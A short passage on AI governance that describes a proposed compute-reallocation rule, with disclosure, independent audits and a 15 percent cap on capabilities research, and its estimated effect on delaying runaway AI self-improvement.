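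Other proposals would regulate how a company divides its compute. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), developers would regularly disclose how they use all their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for research on stronger capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by AI by about a year. Training and experiments for an overtrained model would use more of the capped share than those for an equally capable compute-optimal model. The cap would not cover serving the models to users, for which the overtrained model needs less compute.
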